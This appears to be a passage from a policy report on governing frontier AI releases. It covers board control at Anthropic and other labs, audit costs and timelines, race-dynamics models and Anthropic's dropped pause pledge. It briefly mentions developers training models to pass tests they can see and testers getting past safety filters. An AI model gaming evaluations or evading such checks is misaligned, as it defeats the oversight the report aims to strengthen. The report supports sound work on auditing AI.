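The seven founders' stake is much smaller than their share of the vote. They hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company, according to the sum of the prospectus figures that Financial Express lists. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% and keep the controlling vote. The Class F share has no economic value, and its voting weight adjusts as Anthropic issues new stock.

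Anthropic added the founders' share after its first draft prospectus, in which the trust's power over the board was the main form of control, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The share has no fixed end date, but its special vote is due to end if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days. Libnanews reports that a further 450-day period then begins, after which the company takes the share back without payment.

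Once the founders' share is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, with one group up for election at a time. KSL notes that companies once favored this structure as a defense against hostile takeovers. It would protect both directors who delayed a profitable model and directors who ignored an auditor from angry shareholders.

None of this lets the founders choose the trust's four directors. The trust's majority should therefore prevail in an ordinary board dispute over a release, if the trust has filled its seats and its directors agree.

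### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and designed it from the start so that stockholders could change it and its powers without the trustees' consent. In its 2023 announcement, the company described these "failsafe" provisions, which would require large supermajorities that increased as the trust gained power.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 LessWrong post, suggested that the trust's governing agreement might leave it without real power. This was hard to settle because Anthropic had not published the agreement. In October 2026, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. The post concluded that any means of dismantling the trust must be in the unpublished agreement. It also mentioned a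 separate unpublished voting agreement that might limit which directors the trust can appoint.

Three weeks later, after reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which has no economic rights and votes only on certain matters, presumably including an override of the trust. A safety committee at Anthropic should have its lawyers set out exactly what vote an override requires and how quickly it could happen, since the threat of one could influence the trust's directors long before anyone carried it out.

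A good argument for some kind of override is that trustees can make bad decisions, and Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors. Fortune (2026) compares OpenAI's old structure with that of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which had an independent board that its owner, Unilever, could not easily remove. In the dispute that followed one of that board's decisions, seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. A critic quoted in the article called the arrangement ill-considered because the board could do what it liked, regardless of the damage to Unilever.

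For safety audits, however, the people who hold the override have a conflict of interest. The founders run the company and many employees own shares in it, so both groups can lose money when a launch is late. They may also understand the dangers better than anybody else and might back a delay, but the trust exists for cases when they don't. A reasonable compromise would be a waiting period during which the trustees could publish their objections and the board could keep a disputed model on hold.

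### Alphabet, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

At the other signatories, the most important question for a safety committee is who can replace its members. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controlling shareholder. In autumn 2026, opponents went to the Delaware Court of Chancery to challenge a change to Meta's share structure that would preserve his control, according to Legal 500. xAI belongs to SpaceX, whose stock market listing concentrated power with its chief executive, Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

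An independent committee at either company would oversee the chief executive, who has the most influence over its members' re-election. These directors could still ask hard questions and would still have their legal duties, but they could expect to lose their seats if they halted a release the chief executive wanted. They would be better protected if they had fixed terms and the company had to publish its reasons for removing a member early.

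Outside shareholders can do little to change Meta's conduct, as its record on children's safety shows. The company resisted for years the shareholder activists who raised the issue at its annual meetings, before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, The Straits Times reported. Investors who want an independent audit of Meta's AI would face the same resistance.

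At Alphabet, Google's parent company, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes together, through shares that carry ten votes each, while Sundar Pichai runs the company. An Alphabet committee that clashed with Pichai could appeal to the founders, and would probably need them at least to tolerate its position. Nvidia has no controlling bloc. Jensen Huang, its chief executive and co-founder, owns only a few percent of the shares, so his influence over the board comes more from his reputation than from his votes.

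The most concrete public commitment that all four companies have made since the Accord is the timetable they agreed on 3 December. Listed American companies usually publish the charters of their main board committees. A director at any of the four should check whether a charter explicitly assigns AI safety to a particular committee. If it refers only to "risk", two committees could each assume that the other will read the auditor's report. The charter should also state whether the committee can hire its own advisers and whether it can delay a release while the full board considers it.

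### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had all the formal power it needed to remove him. OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose directors controlled a commercial subsidiary, and they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Within five days Altman was back as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

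Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Fortune reports. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and several venture capital firms pressed for Altman's return, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Many employees held equity in the company, which investors had valued at more than $80 billion. Employees and investors could put pressure on the board without having votes on it, because losing the staff and the money would have left the directors with little to govern.

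The episode is weak evidence that a board can't put safety ahead of profit. Stokel-Walker recounts that a later independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had prompted the dismissal. Fortune mentions reports that safety was part of the reason, and the dynamics inside the board remain disputed, but the review's finding deserves more weight than unattributed reports. If the review is right, the case tested whether a board could remove a popular chief executive and doesn't show whether one could hold back a dangerous model.

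A halt to a release might well be easier to sustain than the firing of a chief executive, because the staff would face a delay rather than lose their leader. A committee with an audit report could also give reasons for its decision, whereas the OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023 offered one sentence about candor and struggled to add to it. A secret report will not persuade employees who are deciding whether to resign, so a committee that may need to stop a launch should agree with the auditor beforehand on a version of the findings that it can show them.

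Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing could not happen at his company. But Gillian Hadfield, a University of Toronto law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could see it happening there too.

Her view seems the safer one to plan around. Anthropic's structure does keep some commercial partners at a distance, because Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which normally carry no vote. But Microsoft didn't need votes to influence OpenAI in 2023, and Anthropic's employees have more formal influence than OpenAI's had, because their Class E stock can be voted on some decisions. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has at least warned investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even at a near-term cost to shareholders.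 That warning would make it harder for shareholders to claim after a halt that they hadn't been told.

### Powers and removals compared

For Alphabet, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, the table shows the default powers, which come from the terms of the Accord and a board's ordinary authority over managers. Each company may assign these powers more precisely in its own rules.

| Company | Who may commission an audit? | Who receives it? | Who may halt a release? | Who can remove those people? |
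|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Management. The Safety and Security Committee can probably require an audit | The committee, if the auditor's contract names it | The chief executive or his delegate. The committee can halt a release over their objection | The Foundation can replace the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. The Foundation's board presumably chooses the committee |
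| Anthropic | Management or the board. The trust can request outside review of a risk report and approves the reviewer | The safety and risk committee, if it takes on the role in the Accord | Management, and presumably the board by majority vote | The trust can remove its four directors. The founders' vote decides the other three seats. The board can dismiss the chief executive |
| Alphabet | Management or the board | The independent board committee promised in the Accord | Management or the board | Page and Brin, if they vote together |
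| Meta | Management or the board | The independent board committee promised in the Accord | Management or the board | Zuckerberg |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Management or the board | The independent board committee promised in the Accord | Management or the board | Chiefly Musk |
| Nvidia | Management or the board | The independent board committee promised in the Accord | Management or the board | Shareholders as a whole |

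## What does an audit cost, and how long does it hold up a release?

A light audit of one AI system might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and a deeper one a million or more. Companies the size of the White House Accord's signatories can easily afford that. Delaying a release can cost them much more, but the length of the delay depends mainly on when the auditors start, which a board can decide in advance.

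### The parts of the cost

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), AVERI's launch paper, gives rough cost estimates for AVERI's assurance levels. An audit at AAL-1, the lightest, might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at AAL-2 $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4, which need continuous access, could cost several million dollars a year. The paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to these numbers, so a board should get quotes before it sets a budget. Automation may lower the price over time, though auditors might spend the savings on more testing as the dangers grow.

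OpenAI pays some outside testers in subsidized computing rather than cash, according to the marketing firm Stan Ventures. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), a developer reported paying some private consultants regardless of what they found. A safety committee should ask to see such terms, because a tester who depends on subsidized computing has a reason to avoid displeasing the developer, even if no single payment depends on the results.

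The developer's own staff also have to give up time. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists the main demands: senior managers negotiate the terms, employees sit for interviews, and lawyers oversee which documents the reviewer sees. The work takes longer if the records are scattered across departments. The paper does not estimate the cost of this time, but a company can. If 20 employees spent a quarter of their time on an eight-week audit, for example, the company would lose 40 weeks of one person's work. Many of those employees would be safety staff, who are already busy before a launch. Appointing one person to handle the auditor's requests, and running an internal review first, should reduce the burden.

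Engineers may have to build a secure environment where auditors can test a model but not copy it. Ideally the developer can't see the tests either, since it could train the model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software for this on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems outside commercial use. Auditors could more simply work on monitored computers in the developer's offices. AVERI's estimates don't list the cost of secure access separately. Much of it should be a one-time expense, because later auditors can use the same environment.

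A single run of a standard test needs little computing. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates the cost at April 2025 prices. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, cost $81 to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and about $1 on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. GAIA Level 3, a set of long tasks for AI assistants, cost $1,265 on GPT-4.5 and $9 on DeepSeek-R1. An audit needs many such runs. Running 20 tests as expensive as GAIA ten times each on GPT-4.5 would cost about $250,000. A developer running its own model would probably pay less than these customer prices, but it couldn't use the chips for anything else during the tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors usually repeat only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

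A leak is the hardest cost to estimate because it is unlikely but could be disastrous. One study cited in the compliance-review paper counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That count is not limited to auditors, so it does not show how likely an auditor is to leak something. An auditor with several clients could also carry information from one developer to another. A company can reduce these risks by logging every file an auditor opens and giving each member of the audit team only part of the material. The audit may also find security weaknesses that a thief could have used.

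### Three schedules for the same eight weeks

The cost of a delay depends on how much the new model would earn and what rivals do in the meantime. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, so an eight-week delay would take up about half that time.

Suppose a developer has just finished training a model and needs seven weeks for its own tests and safeguards. Without an audit, it would release the model at the end of week 7. The table shows what happens if it adds eight weeks of audit work.

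| Schedule | Developer's own testing | Audit work | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit must follow the developer's testing and end before release | Weeks 1–7 | Weeks 8–15 | End of week 15 | 8 weeks |
| Audit runs alongside the developer's testing | Weeks 1–7 | Weeks 1–8 | End of week 8 | 1 week |
| Periodic audit of the organization | Weeks 1–7 | Eight weeks on dates fixed in advance | End of week 7 | None |

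Auditors who start after the developer's own testing can examine the version customers will use, with its final safeguards. This makes their conclusions about the product the most reliable, but it also delays the release the most.

If the auditors start in week 1, they work on versions that are still changing and need the last week to check the final one. Late changes may force them to repeat some tests, and the developer has to give outsiders access to an unfinished system. The forum post *Model access for third parties* points out that models might be available inside a company several months before release, so the developer may have more time for this than the launch calendar suggests. An early start also lets auditors examine the risks of internal use, which begin long before launch. For the same reason, auditors can start during training, as METR is due to do at OpenAI.

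A periodic audit covers things that change slowly, such as who approves a release and whether anyone can override a safeguard. The yearly audit in Illinois's law appears to be of this kind, so it need not delay a launch. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence about the risk of AI agents causing harm inside those companies. It did not decide whether any particular model should be released. The drawback of periodic audits is that a company can have excellent procedures and still train a dangerous model a month after the auditors leave.

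Gomez and colleagues, writing about internal audit, rate model audits high on cost and friction with releases, and say the findings of these audits go out of date fastest. They rate governance audits low on all three measures. A board could therefore audit governance once a year, have outsiders test each important model during development, and reserve a week before launch for testing the final version.

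Any of these audits can cause a longer delay if it uncovers a serious fault, because the company needs time to repair it. Without the audit, the company might have had to make the same repair after release, with customers already exposed. Not every fault needs to stop a launch. Even the most comprehensive approach in the compliance-review paper delays only certain actions, and only until the company complies in key areas.

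### How long outside testers have had

Outside testers have usually had days or weeks with a new model. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods disclosed by evaluators and by developers in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The list leaves out models whose testing periods nobody disclosed, so it may not be typical. These are its entries for 2025 and 2026:

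| Model | Outside tester | Time reported | Access reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | An earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week | Not listed |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | Not listed |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks | First version four weeks before release |
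| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week | An early version, for the UK institute |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | First version on 4 November |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Not listed |
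| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | Not stated | Two versions, the first 12 days before launch |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release versions |

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days (four weeks) of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, has a similar figure for substantially new systems. None of the testing periods in the table is that long. GPT-5 comes closest, since METR received its first version four weeks before release, but it is unclear whether METR kept access until launch.

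Outside testers can get longer access. For GPT-4o, they worked on successive versions of the model from early March 2024, about ten weeks before its release, although miclchen infers the ten-week figure from the dates and does not know how long each tester had.

Extra testing time is less useful if testers have poor access to the model. The Future of Life Institute's survey distinguishes several levels of access, including the ordinary interface with its safety filters on, a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse requests, and tools for retraining the model. A tester with the ordinary interface might spend a week getting past the filters and learn little about what the model could do without them.

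Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. METR noted that it had tested o3 and o4-mini in "only three weeks". Short tests can easily underestimate a model's abilities, because the model may fail a task due to a faulty tool or a badly worded instruction. Testers need time to find such problems and try again.

Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had given outside testers "fairly short notice". The Frontier Model Forum says developers should bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. This makes some sense because a test of an early version may reveal little about the finished product, but it also lets the developer, which has a launch deadline to meet, decide how long the testers get. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model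 is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and developers, with no uniform rules to correct it.

A safety committee can write a minimum number of working days for the audit into the auditor's contract, counted from the day the auditor receives a working version of the model. It can also require extra days if the developer changes the model substantially, and ask the auditor to state in the report how much time it had.

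### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act cost companies

Safety audits are too new to show how their cost changes over the years, but American companies have two decades of experience with a similar check under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting each year, and section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment. The Accord calls for a comparable outside check of safety controls.

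The US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) studied 98 companies that lost an exemption from section 404(b). Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Fees had risen by $80,000 the year before, when some companies paid for early checks, and rose by $47,000 the year after. The sample does not represent all public companies, and the fees also cover the ordinary audit of the accounts.

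Auditors' fees are only part of the cost of an audit. GAO calculated from a 2013 study that these fees made up almost half of the Sarbanes-Oxley section 404 costs of companies subject to the full requirement. If AI audits followed the same pattern, a $500,000 fee would mean a total of about $1 million, not counting any cost of delay. This is a very rough guide, because financial controls don't require large amounts of computing or protection for model weights.

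Larger companies pay more, but not in proportion to their size. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, which GAO cites, internal compliance costs averaged $1 million to $1.3 million at companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion, and about $1.8 million at larger ones. A $1 million cost is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in revenue, while $1.8 million is less than 0.02% for one with $10 billion.

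Some of the audit work is the same whatever the company's size, and large companies can afford better control systems, which leave the auditor less to test. The full requirement can be a large expense for a small company. One biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would raise its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

The costs fell after the first years. GAO reported in 2013 that they had declined since 2004 for companies of every size, and Insurance Journal's *SEC* (2011) reports that a staff study by the Securities and Exchange Commission also found a decline. Regulators helped reduce them in 2007 by removing audit procedures they considered unnecessary. According to one study, companies that first became subject to section 404(b) between 2004 and 2007 saw their audit fees rise by more than 50% in the year they became subject to it,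 compared with 13% in GAO's more recent sample.

The more recent trend is less clear. Protiviti found that internal costs were roughly flat from 2016 to 2023, but one audit committee member told GAO that their company's auditors had spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024. The member said the fee had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million, faster than the company had grown.

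An AI developer can expect to pay most in the first year, when it has to organize its records and build secure access for auditors. It can keep much of the saving in later years even if it changes auditors, provided it owns the records and the test environment. The cost of auditing governance will probably fall, as audit costs did under Sarbanes-Oxley. Testing models may not get cheaper in the same way, because each new model needs new tests.

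Audits cost smaller developers a larger share of their revenue, as they do small public companies. A $600,000 AAL-1 audit would cost 3% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 million, and 0.003% for one with $20 billion. Audits may also have indirect costs. Allen (2025) told a House subcommittee that the outside audit under section 404(b) may reduce investment in innovation at young firms, whatever their size.

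Congress responded by exempting companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares, and later many newly listed companies for up to five years. California and Illinois similarly apply the main duties in their safety laws only to large developers. Exempting small companies is easier to justify for financial audits than for AI audits. An accounting error at a small company mainly hurts its investors and creditors, but a small developer's model could help someone build a weapon.

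A lighter audit may be better than none. The compliance-review paper suggests a minimal version in which the reviewer reads basic governance documents and no release has to wait. That would be affordable but would reveal almost nothing about the model. A small developer with a potentially dangerous model would do better to spend its money on outside tests of that one danger, with safeguards switched off, and postpone the wider company review. If it is growing towards Illinois's threshold, it could also pay for a trial audit a year early, as some public companies did before losing their exemption.

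## Is the delay worth it when rivals may not wait?

An audit before release is worth it if the expected loss it prevents is larger than its fee plus the cost of the delay. The choice gets harder when a company would bear only part of that loss and its rivals keep releasing models. Companies may then skip audits that would have left all of them better off. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work over safety, and there is little sign so far that the halts themselves drove customers away.

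### A formula for a single audit

A board can compare the two sides in one line:

**Net value = p·s·a·L − (F + (T + q·U)·m)**

The part before the minus sign is the expected loss that the audit prevents. A defect has to exist, the auditor has to find it and the board has to act on it, so the formula multiplies the three probabilities. The part in brackets is what the company loses by auditing, including time it may waste on a false alarm. All the values in the table are invented.

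| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model has a serious defect that internal tests missed | 2% |
| s | Chance that the audit finds the defect | 50% |
| a | Chance that the board acts on the finding | 80% |
| L | Loss avoided if it does | $50 billion |
| F | Auditor's fee and the cost of staff time | $10 million |
| T | Weeks by which the audit delays the release | 3 |
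| q | Chance of a false alarm | 5% |
| U | Extra weeks that a false alarm costs | 4 |
| m | Cost to the company of one week's delay | $100 million |

The audit has a 0.8% chance (2% × 50% × 80%) of preventing the $50 billion loss, so its expected benefit is $400 million. The expected delay of 3.2 weeks costs $320 million, and the $10 million fee brings the total cost to $330 million. The audit's expected net benefit is therefore $70 million.

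If the board acts on only half of the serious findings, a falls to 50% and the audit produces a loss of $80 million, even though the auditor does the same work for the same fee. With the other numbers unchanged, the board has to act on at least 66% of the serious findings for the audit to break even. If the auditors work alongside the developer's own testers and add only one week, the audit is worth $270 million. A board has a good deal of control over a and the length of the delay, but it can only estimate p and L.

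One day of delay costs about $14 million, more than the entire audit fee (F), so a board that chooses a cheaper but slower auditor probably loses money.

The formula leaves out the time needed to repair a real defect, but the omission is small in this example. A ten-week repair would cost $1 billion, but the audit has only a 0.8% chance of leading to one, so including it reduces the audit's value by about $8 million. The company might have had to make the same repair after release anyway.

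The weekly cost m is hard to estimate even for a company that publishes its accounts. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If the same share applied, newer models brought in about $1 billion a week. The true m is probably much lower, because customers keep paying for the old model while they wait for the new one, and revenue isn't profit. But if m were $1 billion, the audit in the example would be worth it only if it delayed the release by about a day or less. A company in that position has a strong reason to bring in auditors during development.

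Nobody knows p to within a percentage point, so it may be easier to start by calculating the value at which the audit breaks even. With the other invented numbers, that value is 1.65%, or about one release in 60. Directors can then ask whether they believe their internal tests miss a serious defect less often than that.

### The same audit with a rival

Suppose two identical developers each have to decide whether to wait a week for an audit. A firm that waits alone loses $100 million, of which $80 million goes to its rival because some customers switch. If both wait, each loses only $20 million.

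Suppose also that a firm would bear only $10 billion of the $50 billion loss itself, through lawsuits, lost business and a lower share price, and people outside the firm would bear the rest. The table shows one firm's result in each case, compared with neither firm auditing.

| This firm | Its rival | Result if the firm bears $10 billion | Result if the firm bears all $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
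| Audits | Audits | +$6 million | +$326 million |
| Audits | Skips | −$250 million | +$70 million |
| Skips | Audits | +$256 million | +$256 million |
| Skips | Skips | 0 | 0 |

With $10 billion at stake, the audit prevents an expected loss of $80 million. If both firms audit, each pays $10 million in fees and loses $64 million from 3.2 weeks of shared delay, for a net gain of $6 million. A firm that audits alone bears the full cost of $330 million, for a net loss of $250 million. Its rival gains $80 million for each of the 3.2 weeks, or $256 million in total.

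Each firm does better by skipping the audit, whatever the other does, so both skip it and end up with nothing, when each would have had $6 million if both had audited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if only one firm audited, the world as a whole would benefit. That firm would lose $250 million, but its rival would gain $256 million and people outside the two firms would avoid an expected loss of $320 million.

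If the firm bears all $50 billion, auditing is the better choice whatever the rival does. By auditing, the firm earns $326 million instead of $256 million if the rival audits, and $70 million instead of nothing if the rival skips.

This is the economic case for liability, a legal duty to pay for the harm a model does. But liability has to be heavy to work alone. In this example, a firm changes its decision only if it would bear more than about $41 billion of the loss. Some companies couldn't pay that much, and victims would first have to prove which model had harmed them.

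If a common rule makes both firms audit, each comes out ahead once it bears just over $9 billion in liability. That is much less than it would have to bear without the rule, because the rule removes the reward for not waiting, which liability would otherwise have to outweigh.

But the rule has to delay every firm by about the same number of weeks, and the current ones may not. The White House Accord doesn't define an audit, so one signatory could spend a month on it and another three days. Illinois's yearly audits don't have to come before a release, so they may do little to even out launch delays. Rivals also can't safely settle the matter in private, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products. A board that wants a common rule would do better to have the company lobby for a law, or support a shared testing standard that leaves launch dates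 to each company.

### What models of the AI race add

The best-known model of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each competitor has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines its chance of avoiding disaster. The competitor with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. A disaster leaves every competitor with nothing.

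If two teams with capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 both choose a safety level of 0.8, the stronger team wins, with a score (capability minus safety level) of −0.2 against −0.3. But the weaker team can win by cutting its safety to 0.65, which raises its score to −0.15 and lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 80% to 65%. The stronger team then has a reason to cut its own safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams, greater hostility between teams, and better information about one another's capabilities can each make disaster more likely.

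All the teams in that model choose once, at the same moment, so none can respond to a rival that slows down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other over time. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. Its profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. The further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger comes from development, so a firm that has stopped can still sell what it has already built.

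A firm weighs the percentage gain in profit from going a little further against the added chance of disaster. If another month would raise its profits by 3% and carry a 1% risk, it continues. If the gain is 1% and the risk 3%, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, and both know that the other is rational, they stop by a definite point, because either can stop first knowing that the other will follow.

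This result can fail if a firm learns only after a long delay that its rival has stopped. One possible outcome is then that neither firm ever stops. Distrust is even more damaging. If each firm thinks it quite likely that the other will never stop, every outcome in the model ends in disaster. Faster news usually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can lead a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

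The two models' findings about information are compatible because they concern different facts. A firm has a reason to cut corners if it knows its rival is close behind, but it can stop too without losing ground if it knows the rival has stopped. This suggests that a company that pauses should announce the pause early and let an outside assessor confirm it, without revealing how capable the paused model is.

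According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of a disaster may not deter anyone if everybody would suffer it. A firm that expects its rival to release a dangerous model anyway faces much of the same danger whether or not it waits, so it may decide based only on the prize. Liability doesn't help in the worst case, since there might be no court or company left. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, only the developer that ignores safety runs the risk. That is closer to the worked example in which the firm bears the whole loss and so audits in its own interest.

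These models leave out much that directors need to consider. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can't restart after stopping, whereas real companies pause and resume. The firms also know how dangerous each step is, which is what an audit is supposed to find out. The worked example leaves out customers who pay more for an audited model, and the harm that a rival's defective model could do to the firm. All of the models treat a company as a single decision-maker, with no division between managers who want to launch and directors who might stop them. Directors can use the models to see which way an incentive pushes, but not to work out how many weeks to wait.

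### Anthropic's argument against pausing alone

According to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they would favor a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. A month later, his company, Anthropic, dropped its pledge to pause even if competitors did not.

Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to stop training or delay a release if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of its safety framework, effective 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that the total danger from AI depends on every developer. If one paused while others with weaker protections carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. The paused company would lose its ability to do safety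 research and advance the public benefit, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. An executive told TIME, in a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also had trouble telling when the pledge applied. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the change. Some of the safeguards that the old policy seemed to require at higher levels might have been impossible for one company to put in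 place alone. A report by the research organization RAND, cited in the announcement, found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, recalls enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, because the opposite finding would have forced a very costly pause. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but his account suggests that an automatic pause gives a company's own testers a reason not to find dangerous abilities. An outside auditor chosen by the directors should feel less of that pressure.

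Karnofsky also rejects the idea that developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer to stop together. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, these companies would be the rivals that never stop, and a firm that expects to face one has little reason to stop first. American developers and policymakers have a similar fear about China, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

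### Objections and replies

Williams and Freund object in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a pause would have been a credible warning. A company that gives up revenue shows it takes a danger seriously, and might push governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release would not have the same effect. Karnofsky replies that the evidence will probably stay ambiguous for a long time, and that most people would regard a lone pause as a false alarm. His reply is weaker when an independent auditor has confirmed the danger, because the public then has more than the company's word for it.

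The loss of trust is harder to answer. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic employees had told outsiders the pledge was binding, and that people relied on it. He argues that breaking it makes later agreements between developers, or with governments, harder to reach. He still thinks dropping a promise openly is better than breaking it quietly on the day of a release. Williams and Freund agree, and note that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. The pledge was therefore weaker than many people supposed, but removing it can still encourage other companies to weaken theirs.

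Mowshowitz also fears that the behavior of worse rivals will become an excuse for going ahead at almost any level of risk. Any developer can claim to be the careful one, and an audit is one of the few ways to check. Karnofsky denies that Anthropic will proceed whatever the risk. Under the new policy, if Anthropic thinks the industry's models are highly dangerous and defends going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, it must publish that comparison and explain what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

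*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the gains from winning may be smaller than they look, and that a country or company that speeds up gives its opponents a reason to do the same. If so, a careful developer that refuses to wait helps create the careless competition it fears. This is plausible for companies that watch each other closely, but less convincing for a rival that would go at full speed anyway, which is the kind Karnofsky has in mind.

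The argument against pausing while rivals continue is also much stronger for long pauses than for short ones. Karnofsky was thinking of security standards that might take years to meet. Open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI figures cited by TechCentral.ie. A three-week audit would use up less than a fifth of that lead, while a one-year pause would use up all of it. The nearest competitors are closer than that, and none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed ahead for long, so a company can temporarily lose first place even with a three-week delay. But that is a commercial loss, and it doesn't give the least careful developer control over the future of AI.

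### What remains of the pledge

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could roughly double the speed of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

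These conditions follow the worked example fairly closely, since Anthropic promises to wait when waiting has little downside or when others are careful too. They leave out the most likely case, a close race with rivals of uneven quality. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time.

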